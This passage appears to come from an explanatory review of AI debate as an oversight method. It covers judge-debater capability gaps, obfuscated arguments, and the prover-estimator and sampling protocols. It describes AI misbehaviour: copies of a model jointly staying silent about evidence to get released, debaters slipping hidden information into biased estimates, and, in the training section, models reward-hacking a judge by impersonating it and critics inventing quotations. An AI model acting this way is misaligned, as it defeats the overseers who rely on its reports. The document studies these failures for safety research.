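Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, because a judge has little to learn from debaters near its own level and can't evaluate the arguments of debaters far above it. Human judges presumably had the largest capability gap with the debaters but still benefited, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. The experiments also didn't vary the gap while holding everything else constant, so the explanation remains a guess.

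### Two copies of one model

When a model argues against a copy of itself, the two sides are equally skilful, but they may also overlook the same things. In the earlier calculation, the judge could reach 91% because the critic made different mistakes. If the judge and critic always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the judge would stay at 70%. Similarly, a critic that shares the proposer's blind spot can't point out the errors that result from it.

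Elasky and colleagues' results, where the proposer and the critic were the same model, show signs of this. When critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a bad solution rather than invented a flaw in a good one. On the logic puzzles, errors mostly came from accepting the proposer's way of looking at the puzzle.

A different model used as the opponent might share fewer of the speaker's mistakes, but it may also lack knowledge the speaker has. In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that debate needs the opponent to have the speaker's knowledge. If the speaker is a stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that the opponent can't answer. An ideal opponent would have the speaker's knowledge without its blind spots. Using both a second copy of the speaker, with access to everything the first one read, and a different model of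 similar ability might come closer to this than using either alone. Nobody seems to have tested whether it reveals more omissions.

Carro and colleagues did find that variety helped among judges. When seven AI judges discussed a debate, a panel of different models with different assigned personalities improved from 58% to 64%, while a panel of identical models fell from 51% to 48%. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the personalities, and it tested variety among judges rather than debaters.

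#### An interest in silence

Rewarding only the winner of a debate doesn't guarantee that two copies of a model have opposing goals. Suppose an overseer asks whether the model is safe to release, and its goal of being released outweighs its goal of winning debates. Both copies then gain by leaving out the same evidence, like the two drug companies whose products share a side effect. The overseer would take the opponent's silence as a sign that there was nothing to find.

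An opponent that wants only to win has no reason to correct an omission that doesn't affect the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win in several honest ways, and can choose the one that also serves some other purpose. For example, an AI that correctly says a company's accounts are in order could support this with facts that also flatter one of the company's managers. An opponent that objected would still lose, because the accounts are in order.

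Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of the problem in which a debater reports a long series of estimates, and the judge rejects an estimate only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. The debater can push each estimate slightly in one direction without losing, and the information these shifts convey about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent look for a persistent bias across several rounds as well as for errors in each one. This makes such a bias harder to maintain, but it doesn't stop a debater who argues in ordinary language from choosing which true facts to present.

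### Arguments too long to check

An opponent may know that the other side is wrong but be unable to show where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

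In their method, a debater supports the wrong answer with a substantial claim that sounds reasonable but has only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater doesn't know which one.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but may have no practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. If exactly one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random will find it only 10% of the time.

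The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument about physics had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest opponent says about a bad argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among the assumptions a developer would need in order to rely on debate.

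#### Pricing the flaw instead of finding it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

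Here is a simplified version with one round. The prover divides a number's possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both AIs know that exactly one of these claims is false, but not which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, the prover gains the difference of 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains

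0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can't benefit from a flaw it can't locate either. If all ten claims were true, an honest prover could do the same and gain 0.1 every time.

This advantage disappears as arguments get longer. If an argument has a million necessary claims, a dishonest estimator can give each a probability of 99.9999%, and an honest prover gains only a millionth from correcting any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, for some fairly small *ρ*. For a chain of a million necessary steps, *ρ* is a million. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are true, which protects the overseer from being misled but makes the method less useful.

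The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects by defining stability differently. In the online discussion, Barnes praises the mathematics but says it doesn't solve the examples from her experiments with Christiano. The honest arguments in those examples were unstable, as is any proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agrees that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. Whether most important questions have stable arguments is still an open empirical question.

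#### Checking a sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose an AI called Alice says most of the 99 papers on a question support her claim, and marks 66 of them as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, can check ten of the 66 at random and find one she misdescribed 96% of the time.

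If Alice marks only 50 papers, one mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this sensitive. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that claim. For every question, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The earlier protocol protects against a dishonest prover only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

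But random checks catch only false descriptions of the papers on Alice's list. If there are 300 papers and she lists only the 99 most favourable, Bob could check every one and find nothing wrong. To correct the list, he would also need to be allowed to add the papers she left out.

### What happens when debaters train

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained for debate. Training could make an opponent better at finding omissions, or better at fooling the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini model decided whether they were right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used only the judge's decisions as the reward.

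Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy doesn't fall with further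 training is valuable.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think training will usually produce critics that fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which found that accuracy rose but critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

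When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the first AI reply then made the judge more reliable. This helps explain why rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A reply is most useful when the objection may be false and the judge can't check it alone. If both sides can say only true things, there are no fabrications to expose, though a reply can still explain why a fact matters less than it seems.

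Training can also affect whether an opponent stays silent. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to lead the weaker judge to the wrong conclusion, including by defending wrong solutions. At first these critics often overlooked obvious errors. They kept bluffing during training, and the judge's decisions were less reliable than in ordinary debate training, but the model's solutions still became about as accurate. The researchers call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has already learned.

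Recognizing the truth and convincing a judge of it also turned out to be different skills. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently to provide a useful training signal. The mathematics problems also contained all the information needed to solve them, so training on them did not encourage critics to search for facts that the other side had left out.
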